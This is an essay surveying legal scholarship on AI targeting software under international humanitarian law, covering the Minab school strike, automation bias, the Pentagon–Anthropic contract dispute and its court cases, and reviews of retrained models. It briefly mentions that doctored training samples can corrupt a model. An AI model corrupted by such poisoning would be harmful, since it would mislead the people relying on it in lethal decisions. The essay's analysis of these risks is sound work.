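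Woodcock and Dorsey cite reports that US forces struck about 5,000 targets in the first 96 hours and that Grok, xAI's language model, generated 2,000 of them. Grok reportedly ran inside Palantir's targeting platform, the Maven Smart System, as did Anthropic's Claude. The 5,000 targets amount to about 52 an hour, compared with Elliott's figure of 36 for Gaza. At that rate, Woodcock and Dorsey argue, people mostly approve what the platform shows them and lose the pauses, which they call friction, when someone might doubt a record or look for a newer picture. IHL assumes that someone has a real opportunity to check before an attack, so software that removes it puts the law under "structural strain" even if every rule stays in force.

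They add a less obvious danger. IHL judges a commander by what a reasonable commander would have done. If every army works at machine speed, a check that takes an hour may come to look unreasonable, and commanders may excuse more civilian deaths as honest mistakes. The law should resist that reasoning, at least for buildings. A school does not move, and the United States and Israel chose when to begin this war, so they could have checked the site, which had been on file for years, before the first morning.

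But for the same reason, haste alone cannot explain what happened at Minab. Reporting since July has pointed first to bad intelligence. In September Bloomberg described the unreleased Pentagon review, and Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, summarised its findings as flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI, though the headline mentions only AI. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese report on the American coverage, gives more detail. The military had identified the site as a military facility years earlier. Commercial satellite pictures from 2018 already showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. Analysts noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system not connected to the main database.

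Armies made this kind of error before they had AI. In 1999 NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after failures of intelligence and procedure. At Minab, even a patient analyst who consulted only the main database would have found the same wrong entry the software used, though one who looked at a recent satellite picture would probably have stopped the strike.

AI's role in the strike is less clear. *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the school site. In the same article, the retired general David Petraeus says he believes a person made the final decision, but he is not speaking from first-hand knowledge. Nothing published so far shows that Grok or Claude had anything to do with this target. It is a reasonable inference, but only an inference, that the pace of the campaign kept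 someone from checking the target.

The best evidence for Woodcock and Dorsey's view comes from American officials, whose remark 凤凰网 also relayed. They said some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent information in the files. Palantir's spokesperson said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence. If the officials are right, people took the absence of a warning to mean that the file was sound, when nobody had checked it. That would be automation bias even if the software did everything its makers had promised.

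Georgia Hinds, an ICRC legal adviser writing in a personal capacity, had warned of something close to this in the 2024 symposium. In *A (Pre)cautionary Note About Artificial Intelligence in Military Decision Making*, Hinds (2024) accepted that such software can help commanders gather the information the law requires, but wanted them to check its output against other kinds of intelligence. Hinds pointed out that a building is not a military target just because it is missing from a no-strike list, since most civilian buildings are not on any list.

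In September, a UN fact-finding mission took a harsher view of the strike, finding reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, according to Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*. The mission concluded that the school building was itself the target, rejecting the idea that missiles meant for a neighbouring military site had gone astray. That conclusion fits the reports of an outdated file, because someone can deliberately aim at a building without knowing that it is a school.

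It is also hard to tell from one strike whether such software makes war more or less deadly for civilians overall. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, finds no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. Maven did not necessarily cause the rise in deaths, since the intensity of the fighting and the rules for approving strikes also matter. But those who promote the software as a way to spare civilians bear the burden of proof.

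### Who answers for a mistake

Gary Corn, a former US Army lawyer who teaches at American University, objected in 2024 to treating AI as something that could itself be blamed. His *De-anthropomorphizing Artificial Intelligence* describes it as a computational tool that speeds up whatever people use it for. Governments already agree that humans must remain responsible, but Corn asks what exactly humans are responsible for. He fears that vague promises of accountability will turn into strict liability for civilian deaths, a standard that states have never accepted in war, where reasonable mistakes are not crimes.

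Corn therefore concludes that an officer should not be blamed for an unforeseeable fault in a system that reviewers had certified as reliable. An officer who ignores signs of trouble has a weaker defence. This standard is fair to individuals, but at Minab it could leave nobody to blame. The officers relied on the platform, Palantir disclaims responsibility for the data, and according to the former analyst, the people in charge of the database had come to regard its condition as acceptable.

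Bode and Nadibaidze, who also contributed to the 2024 symposium, explain why blame is spread in this way. Their *Human-machine Interaction in the Military Domain and the Responsible AI Framework* (2024) describes "distributed agency", in which programmers and the workers who label training data shape a decision long before an officer sees it. They find the language of responsible AI too vague to define each person's obligations. In the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025), Anna Greipl argues that IHL assumes a rational decision-maker who is free of emotion and in control of the tools, which makes a supposedly neutral machine look like an improvement. But the machine contains its developers' assumptions, and may mark a civilian with an unusual walk as a threat.

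Tsvetelina van Benthem, a legal scholar at Oxford, offers a way to sort out the cases. van Benthem (2024), in *Responsible Deployments of Militarised AI*, wrote about autonomous weapons, but the reasoning also fits strikes that people approve. An unintended engagement is one whose manner or consequences the attacker neither wanted nor foresaw as virtually certain. Armies often call such events accidents. Van Benthem replies that the word has no legal effect, since an accident neither justifies an attack nor excuses a state from responsibility. Some unintended engagements are lawful and others are not, depending on what the attacker knew or could have found out. (HCSS (2025), a Dutch research centre, cautions against adopting the term "unintended engagements" uncritically, because it may not match established legal standards.)

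Van Benthem describes a narrow and a broad reading of the ban on attacking civilians. On the narrow reading, attackers violate it if they doubt whether the target is military and strike anyway. On the broad reading, they also violate it if they had no doubt but should have had one. An officer who saw only the main database on 28 February may have had no doubts about Minab, and if so would not have violated the ban on the narrow reading. On the broad reading, the officer would have violated it if a reasonable officer would have looked at a newer picture. A reasonable officer probably would have, given how easy it was to get one.

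Woodcock and Dorsey suggest that relying on information known to be outdated was reckless. That charge better fits people who knew the database was outdated and didn't update it than an officer who may never have heard of the problem. But the duties van Benthem discusses bind the state fighting the war, and a state can fail in its duty to verify targets even if no individual official had a guilty mind.

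### A faked signature

The enemy may also corrupt the information on purpose. Suppose the enemy hides an air-defence radar to protect it and has software transmit a convincing copy of the radar's signal from the edge of a village. The attacking army's sensors identify the copy as a real radar, and its targeting software puts the location at the top of a list. An officer approves the strike, and the missile kills twelve villagers.

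Corn's *Law of Armed Conflict Implications of AI-Induced Fog of War* discusses this problem in the 2026 symposium. Lawful deception is much older than AI. On D-Day the Allies dropped dummy parachutists over inhabited parts of Normandy to draw German troops away from the beaches. Generative AI lets an army produce large numbers of false radar, heat and sound signatures designed to be read by machines rather than people.

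Corn first asks who controlled the weapon. Under Rule 45 of the Oslo Manual, a restatement of the law by experts, a person who seizes control of a weapon system becomes responsible for its use "in accordance with the degree and the duration of the control exercised". If the defenders had hacked the missile in flight and steered it into the village, they would be responsible for the deaths. If both sides had been fighting over control when it crashed, it might be impossible to assign responsibility to either. In the example, the defenders did not interfere with the missile itself, while the attackers chose the target and could have sent a drone to check it. Corn is reluctant to count deceiving an enemy as controlling the enemy's weapon, because attackers could then argue that they no longer had to take precautions themselves.

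According to Corn, the Manual allows that a party may also be responsible for civilian harm it could foresee, at least under the general duty to take precautions. An army that puts a false radar beside a village can predict who will die if the decoy draws a missile, whereas it would bear little responsibility if the radar were on an empty hillside and the missile hit a shepherd nobody expected. Hinds's post supports this by noting that the duty of constant care covers military operations in general, including defensive preparations, and not only attacks.

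The defenders' fault would not excuse the attackers. Once an army knows that its enemy fakes signatures, one matching signal is poor evidence, and feasible precautions should include a second source of a different kind. But the more often armies deceive each other's machines, the easier it becomes to dismiss a true warning. Before Russia bombed the theatre in Mariupol in 2022, Ukrainians had written the Russian word for "children" outside both entrances. Van Benthem imagines an autonomous weapon in the same attack and asks whether it would detect the sign, and whether it might treat it as a ruse.

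Corn leaves open what happens when the software chooses where to place the decoys. The commander may then not know which village is at risk. But a commander who lets the software place decoys anywhere can foresee that some will end up near homes, and could prevent it from putting them in inhabited places.

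## The Pentagon–Anthropic dispute and checks before use

A commander can restrict targeting software only after the army has it. In early 2026 Anthropic tried to restrict its product in advance, by contract, and the US government responded by trying to exclude the company from defence work.

### Two limits

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's large language model, since 2024. Anthropic's terms barred the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, meaning weapons that fire with no human involvement. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not directly see what the military did with the model, according to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026).

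At first the Pentagon accepted the terms. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon asked for a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, ordered that every contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause, and on 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to agree. If Amodei refused, the Pentagon would label the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits.

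Amodei refused on 26 February. On the same day, Dorsey, Schwarz, Ingvild Bode, Neil Renic and Zena Assaad wrote in *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails* that Anthropic's limits went further than its competitors' but were still "quite minimal". Assaad teaches engineering at the Australian National University, and all five advise the Responsible by Design Institute on legal reviews. They favour the approach it is named after, in which engineers build legal and ethical limits into a military system from the start.

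A ban on mass surveillance of Americans does not protect anyone else. A ban on fully autonomous weapons does not cover AI-DSS, so an officer could approve a hundred machine-generated targets an hour without violating it. US forces reportedly used Claude, inside Palantir's software, in the January raid that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, and neither ban would obviously have prevented that use.

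The group was more troubled by who decides what "lawful" means. They returned to this on 2 March, after President Trump had ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and the United States and Israel had attacked Iran. In *(Ir-)Responsible by Design*, Dorsey, Schwarz and colleagues regarded the attack as a stark violation of the ban on the use of force. They objected that the government responsible for it also wanted to judge what its AI could lawfully do. They didn't want AI companies to decide this either. In their view, a supplier's limits can add a layer of precaution but can't replace the legal review that Article 36 requires of states. They called for binding international rules so that those who gain from a loose definition of "lawful" would not write it.

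Hours after news of the designation broke, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon and said it had secured the same red lines. The reported wording bars its system from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Dorsey and colleagues found this open to flexible interpretation. The clause also applies only where another rule already requires human control, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own policy. Anthropic's limit went further by withholding Claude from uses that might well be legal, since IHL does not expressly ban autonomous weapons and the Pentagon's directive on them allows them after extra reviews.

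The Pentagon's best argument is that a government answers to a legislature, courts and voters for how it fights, and a software company does not. Hegseth told Amodei that Anthropic's concerns were understandable but that no vendor would hold a veto over the department. Officials added that military operations often fall into grey zones. A planner who wants to track thousands of phones in a foreign city full of American residents may need someone to decide within the hour whether that counts as mass surveillance of Americans. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to the uncertainty that follows when a supplier of critical software keeps control over lawful uses of it.

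This is a good reason to buy a different model, and Hegseth said other vendors were available, but it is a much weaker reason to punish Anthropic. Amodei had accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation, and offered to help the Pentagon move off Claude. Anthropic also had no power to refuse in the middle of an operation, which would have been more of a veto than a limit both sides sign in advance.

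Much of Anthropic's case rested on reliability. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake might cause. Dorsey and colleagues went further, arguing that language models should be kept well away from targeting decisions for the foreseeable future because they produce confident errors and a small number of doctored samples can corrupt a model of any size. These judgments were about the models of early 2026, and companies have since released newer ones. Dorsey and colleagues recognized that an objection based on reliability, like Anthropic's, disappears once a model is good enough. Their other objection is that people who work under a machine's authority gradually stop exercising moral judgment. Better models could make that worse, because an officer would have less reason to doubt them.

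### Two courts

Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws, so the company had to sue in two courts. On 27 August the California court ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. The government's entire rationale was in a four-page memorandum written after two of the three actions Anthropic was challenging. The government's lawyers had since backed away from the main allegation, that Anthropic kept back-door access to its models, and relied instead on a lack of trust, citing the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

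The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California did not believe that officials feared sabotage. Days before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security, and immediately after it the Pentagon was still pursuing a contract with the company. The court held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it a hearing before the designation and violated the statute. But it added that the Pentagon may choose whichever AI vendor it likes.

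The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled on the parallel designation under a 2018 law on procurement security. In April it refused to suspend the designation because it was unwilling to manage how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one, with Judge Karen Henderson dissenting. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude's continued use in its systems as a national security risk, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

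On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports. On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

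Both courts were deciding what the government may do to a supplier that refuses its terms, and neither had to decide whether Claude could lawfully help run an autonomous weapon. If the September ruling stands, a company that insists on limits risks losing business with other defence contractors as well as its Pentagon contract. Few boards would take that risk for a clause they cannot enforce, so civilians will have to depend mainly on states' own tests and reviews for protection.

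### What companies test

In *Testing the Limits* (August 2026), Dorsey and Sarah Shoker, who formerly led OpenAI's geopolitics team, pointed out that AI companies designed most of their existing tests for purposes other than military use. The companies, which set most of their own safety standards, check for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and run benchmarks to compare their models with competitors' models. But the tests that decide whether a model is safe enough to sell, even to a government, do not cover international law or military decision-making. Lawmakers tend to copy the companies' list of risks. An Illinois bill, for example, requires companies to evaluate "catastrophic risks", a category that has usually left out AI decision-support systems (AI-DSS).

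For targeting, Shoker and Dorsey want evaluators to test the model together with its data, interface and operators, the chain of command and the pace of work. A benchmark that measures how often a model labels a building correctly can't measure whether a tired officer on the fortieth entry notices that the satellite picture is eight years old. A better test might look like a military exercise. The organisers would plant known errors in a target list, such as a school filed as a barracks, have officers work at wartime speed, and count how many errors get through. They would then repeat the exercise at a slower pace, and again without the software.

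IHL sets no passing score for such a test. Shoker and Dorsey would judge a system by whether the people using it can still verify targets, exercise judgment and take precautions. They want the state to prove this before deployment, so that civilians and researchers do not have to prove harm afterwards. They add that better technology can raise the legal standard. If software can show an officer an up-to-date map of schools and hospitals in seconds, checking that map becomes a feasible precaution.

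The Pentagon says it has built something like this. In a report to Congress, it described a layer of civilian information for Maven and an AI assistant that cut the time to validate such information by 97 per cent in an army exercise. Shoker and Dorsey reply that saving time does not ensure accuracy. They add that the Pentagon's civilian protection centre shrank from roughly 40 people to nine during 2025, which leaves few people to do the checking.

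Their demand goes beyond settled law in one respect, because no general rule of IHL obliges states to publish the proof. States do have to verify targets, and many have to review weapons. The demand would also be stronger if it required the software to be compared with human analysts. Armies never had to prove that analysts with paper maps could comply with IHL, and software that misses some errors may still catch more than those analysts did.

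### The duty to ensure respect

Common Article 1 offers a legal basis for much of what Shoker and Dorsey want. Roscini, in *Military AI and Common Article 1*, reads the undertaking "to ensure respect" as a duty of due diligence that lasts as long as the system does. Under this duty, a state must take all reasonable measures to prevent foreseeable violations of IHL, by training operators in a system's limitations, testing and reviewing it repeatedly, and investigating incidents, but it does not have to guarantee that no violation will ever occur. The United States has ratified the Geneva Conventions, so Common Article 1 binds it even though Article 36 does not.

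On Roscini's reading, the duty also covers companies under the state's jurisdiction. Legislation should require developers to assess their systems against IHL from the outset. Contracts should require suppliers to demonstrate adequate testing and legal review, and the systems should be monitored after delivery. In the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic asked for restrictions and the Pentagon wanted to remove them. If Roscini is right, the Pentagon could reject Anthropic's terms but would then have to take reasonable precautions of its own. The weakness of this reading is that "reasonable" leaves a government a good deal of room to decide it has done enough.

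The old dispute over whether the article covers the conduct of allies matters for AI. Suppose a government gives an ally a targeting model and the satellite data to run it, despite good evidence that the ally bombs homes on weak intelligence. On the broad reading, which includes allies, the government must assess the risk before helping, withhold the help if violations are foreseeable, and use whatever lawful influence it has to stop them. The ICRC, several states and the International Court of Justice have read the article this way. Others think it covers only people on a state's own territory or under its jurisdiction. Roscini explains what would follow if the broad reading were correct, without trying to settle the dispute.

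Roscini argues that a state's duty to regulate private companies at home covers their exports, so an export licence would require a risk assessment on either reading. A sceptic could object that a foreign army would still commit any resulting violation. The disagreement matters a great deal to smaller states, many of which will never build a targeting model but may supply an ally with data or components for one.

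### A model retrained after approval

In *Legal Reviews of Military AI*, Goussac and Liivoja call legal reviews essential but insufficient. Reviews are essential partly because Article 36 requires them, and Goussac and Liivoja argue that Common Article 1 does too, including for systems that are not obviously weapons. No international inspectors verify military AI, so reviews are also the main way for states to reassure one another, provided states disclose something about how and when they conduct them.

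For example, an army might review a model that finds mobile missile launchers in drone footage and approve it for use in open desert, with an officer confirming each target. Six months later, the company might retrain the model on farmland footage and send an update.

The army must first decide whether the update needs a new review. Lawyers developed these reviews for weapons that change little after approval, but companies keep modifying AI. Goussac and Liivoja ask when a modification makes a system new enough to review again. The best guide is probably how the modification changes what the system does. A redesigned menu may not need a new review, although one that hides a warning might. Using the system in a new kind of terrain certainly requires one.

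The next problem is reliability, because the old test results no longer apply to the updated model. Suppose the old version found 90 per cent of launchers and mistook one tractor in a thousand for a launcher, while the new version finds 95 per cent but mistakes one tractor in a hundred. In a district with 20 launchers and 2,000 tractors, the old version would produce about 20 alerts, two of them false. The new one would produce about 39, 20 of them false. The company could truthfully advertise better detection even though most alerts would now be for farmers' tractors. Repeating the original desert tests would not reveal this. Ordinary testing might also miss doctored pictures that an enemy had slipped into the new training data.

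The company holds most of the information that would settle these questions. It may treat its data as a trade secret, and the army may have nobody who can interpret that data. An army that rents the model as a service might not notice the update. The kind of contract Roscini recommends would help if it required the company to announce each retraining, hand over the test results and keep the old version running until the reviewers had finished.

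The model's many possible uses also make it harder to review. The army might lend it to border police, where human rights law would apply, or use its output to decide whether to strike another country in self-defence, where the law on the use of force would apply. Reviewers who considered only the rules on attacks would miss both. Goussac and Liivoja therefore want a review to state the conditions under which a system is lawful, not just permit or prohibit it.

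Even an excellent review could not determine how many false alerts are too many, or whether an officer should have to confirm each one. A review applies existing law, and Goussac and Liivoja stress that it does not create new standards or lead states to agree on how to interpret existing ones. Two governments could review the same update in good faith and reach opposite decisions on whether to approve it.

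### Proposals from 2024

Some contributors to the 2024 symposium had already proposed ways to organise these checks. In *A Risk Framework for AI-Enabled Military Systems*, Shanahan (2024) sorts military AI into five tiers. The first covers weapons so dangerous that most states would not want anyone to use or even develop them, such as AI that replaces human judgment about launching nuclear weapons. The second covers permitted high-risk weapons, and the third covers permitted medium-risk weapons, which normally include purely defensive systems. The fourth covers decision-support software directly linked to combat, and the fifth covers software for matters such as personnel or finance.

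Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's pioneering AI programme, Project Maven, thought critics underestimated the existing safeguards. The Pentagon's directive requires senior officials to review an autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding, and lawyers take part throughout. His confidence depends on those lawyers, and Shoker and Dorsey report that Hegseth has since ordered a second "ruthless review" of the military's legal corps. The ranking is also questionable, because it places targeting software below every permitted weapon and suggests that armies might tolerate more risk from it. The Minab strike suggests that a wrong entry on a target list can be as deadly as a faulty missile, whatever part software played there.

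Australia prefers to spread control over a system's whole life. *Bridging the Legal Gap Between Principles and Standards in Military AI* (Sanders, 2024) describes the "system of control" that Australia presented to the GGE in 2019. Its nine stages run from government strategy through testing, legal review and rules of engagement to an evaluation after use. A person may not need to intervene when the weapon fires, because people have already limited what it can do. For example, programmers might block strikes in places where nobody can assess proportionality in advance. But the stages largely describe what a modern military already does, and Sanders warned that a government could adopt the scheme without changing anything. With so many stages, everyone involved might also assume that someone else was responsible for legality.

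At DARPA, Crootof helped research managers ask how others might misuse a technology, and who would bear the risk, before anyone had built it. In an urban reconnaissance project, ethics advisers recommended a more transparent system with a less biasing interface, and the engineers adopted the changes because they considered them good engineering. Crootof did not expect such questions to catch everything, since nobody working on computer networks in 1969 could have foreseen social media. She also wanted a mechanism to compensate all civilians harmed in war, because some accidents will kill civilians even when no one has committed a crime and no state has broken the law.
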